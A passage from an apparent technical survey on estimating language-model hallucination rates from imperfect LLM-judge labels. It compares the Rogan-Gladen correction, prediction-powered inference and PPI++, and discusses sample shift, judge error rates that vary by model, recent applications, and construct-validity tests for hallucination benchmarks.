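Rogan and Gladen (1978) published this correction for disease screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the correction changes an observed hallucination rate of 9.25% to $0.0425/0.85=5\%$.

The denominator, called Youden's $J$, is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels unrelated to the truth. Dividing by $J$ magnifies any error in the numerator, fivefold if $J=0.2$. Sensitivity and specificity are also uncertain, because they come from a limited sample. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate $\hat\theta$:

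$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\hat\theta)^2\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\hat\theta^2\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right].$$

Here $p$ is the observed rate among $n$ judged answers, $q_1$ is the sensitivity estimated from $m_1$ hallucinated answers, and $q_0$ is the specificity estimated from $m_0$ correct answers. When hallucinations are rare, the middle term dominates, so checking more correct answers narrows the interval most.

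#### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity. People check a random sample of the answers, subtract the judge's hallucination rate in that sample from their own, and add the difference to the judge's rate on the full set. Suppose people find hallucinations in 6% of the sample, the judge finds them in 10% of the same sample, and the judge's rate on the full set is 9.25%. The estimate is $9.25+(6-10)=5.25\%$.

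A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

$$\text{estimate}=\text{human rate in sample}+\lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on full set}-\text{judge's rate in sample}).$$

The estimator does not use the judge at $\lambda=0$ and is the same as the basic method at $\lambda=1$. Researchers choose $\lambda$ to minimize the variance.

The table compares the methods for a model with a true hallucination rate of 5%. The judge labels 2,000 answers with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. People label another 200, drawn at random from the same model's output. The margins are large-sample approximations.

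| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 9.25% | ±1.3 |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates known exactly | 5% | ±1.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates estimated from the 200 answers | 5% | ±3.9 |
| The 200 human labels alone | 5% | ±3.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5% | ±3.4 |
| PPI++ ($\lambda\approx0.44$) | 5% | ±2.4 |

The uncorrected result has the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the true value. The Rogan-Gladen interval becomes more than twice as wide once it includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In this example, ignoring the judge and using only the 200 human labels would be better than applying that correction. PPI++ does best, making the estimate from 200 human labels about as precise as one from 320 human labels alone. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more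 capable than the model it grades, no such method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

#### When the checked sample differs

Prediction-powered inference needs a checked sample that resembles the full set. Suppose the researchers had chosen a sample in which half the answers were hallucinated. People would label 50% of it hallucinated, and the judge would label 47.5%. The basic method would add the 2.5-point difference to the judge's 9.25% estimate for the full set, giving 11.75%, which is further from the true 5%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 5%, because it uses separate error rates for hallucinated and correct answers.

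*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found the same trade-off with another method, which calibrates numerical judge scores. That method's intervals were nine times narrower than Rogan-Gladen's, but its estimates were off by up to 14 percentage points when the checked sample had a different share of correct answers. Rogan-Gladen's bias stayed below one point.

Rogan-Gladen fails if the judge's error rates change from one model to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports that, on biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In the paper's case study, correcting both models with one model's error rates could reverse the comparison, with an interval clearly in favour of the worse model. Checking a separate sample for each model avoids this but takes more work.

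#### Recent uses

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the Rogan-Gladen correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. On a checked sample, its LLM judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The intervals around the paper's estimates include the uncertainty in both figures, which matters because three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-alarm rate from about 1% to 9%.

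The correction can also give impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of whether recommended products exist in a catalogue, three of the four corrected rates for a film dataset were below zero. The specificity estimate was based on only three checked items, so the study kept the uncorrected rates as its main result.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a corrected difference between two experimental conditions with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points. A larger checked sample would narrow the interval, but the result would still depend on the judge's error rates being the same in the checked sample and the target data.

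These methods correct a model's hallucination rate but do not identify which labels are wrong. A similar correction for a detector's AUROC would divide its distance from 0.5 by $a+b-1$, the factor by which random label errors shrink that distance. In the earlier example with eight answers, the label errors were correlated with wording, so this correction would give the wording detector an impossible AUROC of 1.5. Scoring the detector directly against a random sample of human-checked answers avoids assuming that label errors are random.

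### Testing construct validity

All these corrections treat the human-checked labels as the truth. If the people who checked them applied the wrong criterion, the corrected rate will still measure the wrong quantity, though more accurately. Testing for that requires evidence other than the labels.

One test asks whether hallucination benchmarks agree with each other more than they agree with general ability. Stronger models tend to do better on most tests, so two benchmarks can rank models similarly without measuring anything specific to hallucination. The partial correlation formula from the discussion of length can separate the two explanations. In this invented example, each correlation is calculated across many models:

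| | Mostly general ability | Something more specific |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two hallucination benchmarks | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correlation of each with general ability | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Correlation between the two after controlling for ability | 0.28 | 0.73 |

A high remaining correlation can also come from a flaw the benchmarks share, such as using the same LLM judge or penalising long answers. The test is more convincing when the benchmarks use different labelling methods. Random label errors, by contrast, weaken the correlation between two benchmarks even if both measure the same thing.

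In their audit, Land and Bikel estimated a single general ability for each model and measured how sharply performance on each of 32 groups of items rose with that ability. The slope was lowest for the factuality items in RewardBench 2, at 3.6, while the others ranged from 3.9 to 15. This may mean that factuality is partly separate from general ability, but noisier labels would also lower the slope.

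Researchers can also change something that should not affect the score. For example, repeating a sentence adds no false claims, but it changed detector scores in the ROUGE-L experiment by Janiak and colleagues. Inserting a false claim into a correct answer should change its label under either criterion.

Bang and colleagues distinguish hallucination from factual error, and argue that people often mistake TruthfulQA for a hallucination benchmark when it measures factuality. To test which of the two a benchmark measures, researchers could train one copy of a model to decline when it is unsure and give another copy a search engine. Declining should only reduce hallucinations, while searching should also increase correct answers. If the benchmark's score improves only for the copy with the search engine, it is probably measuring knowledge rather than the tendency to make things up.
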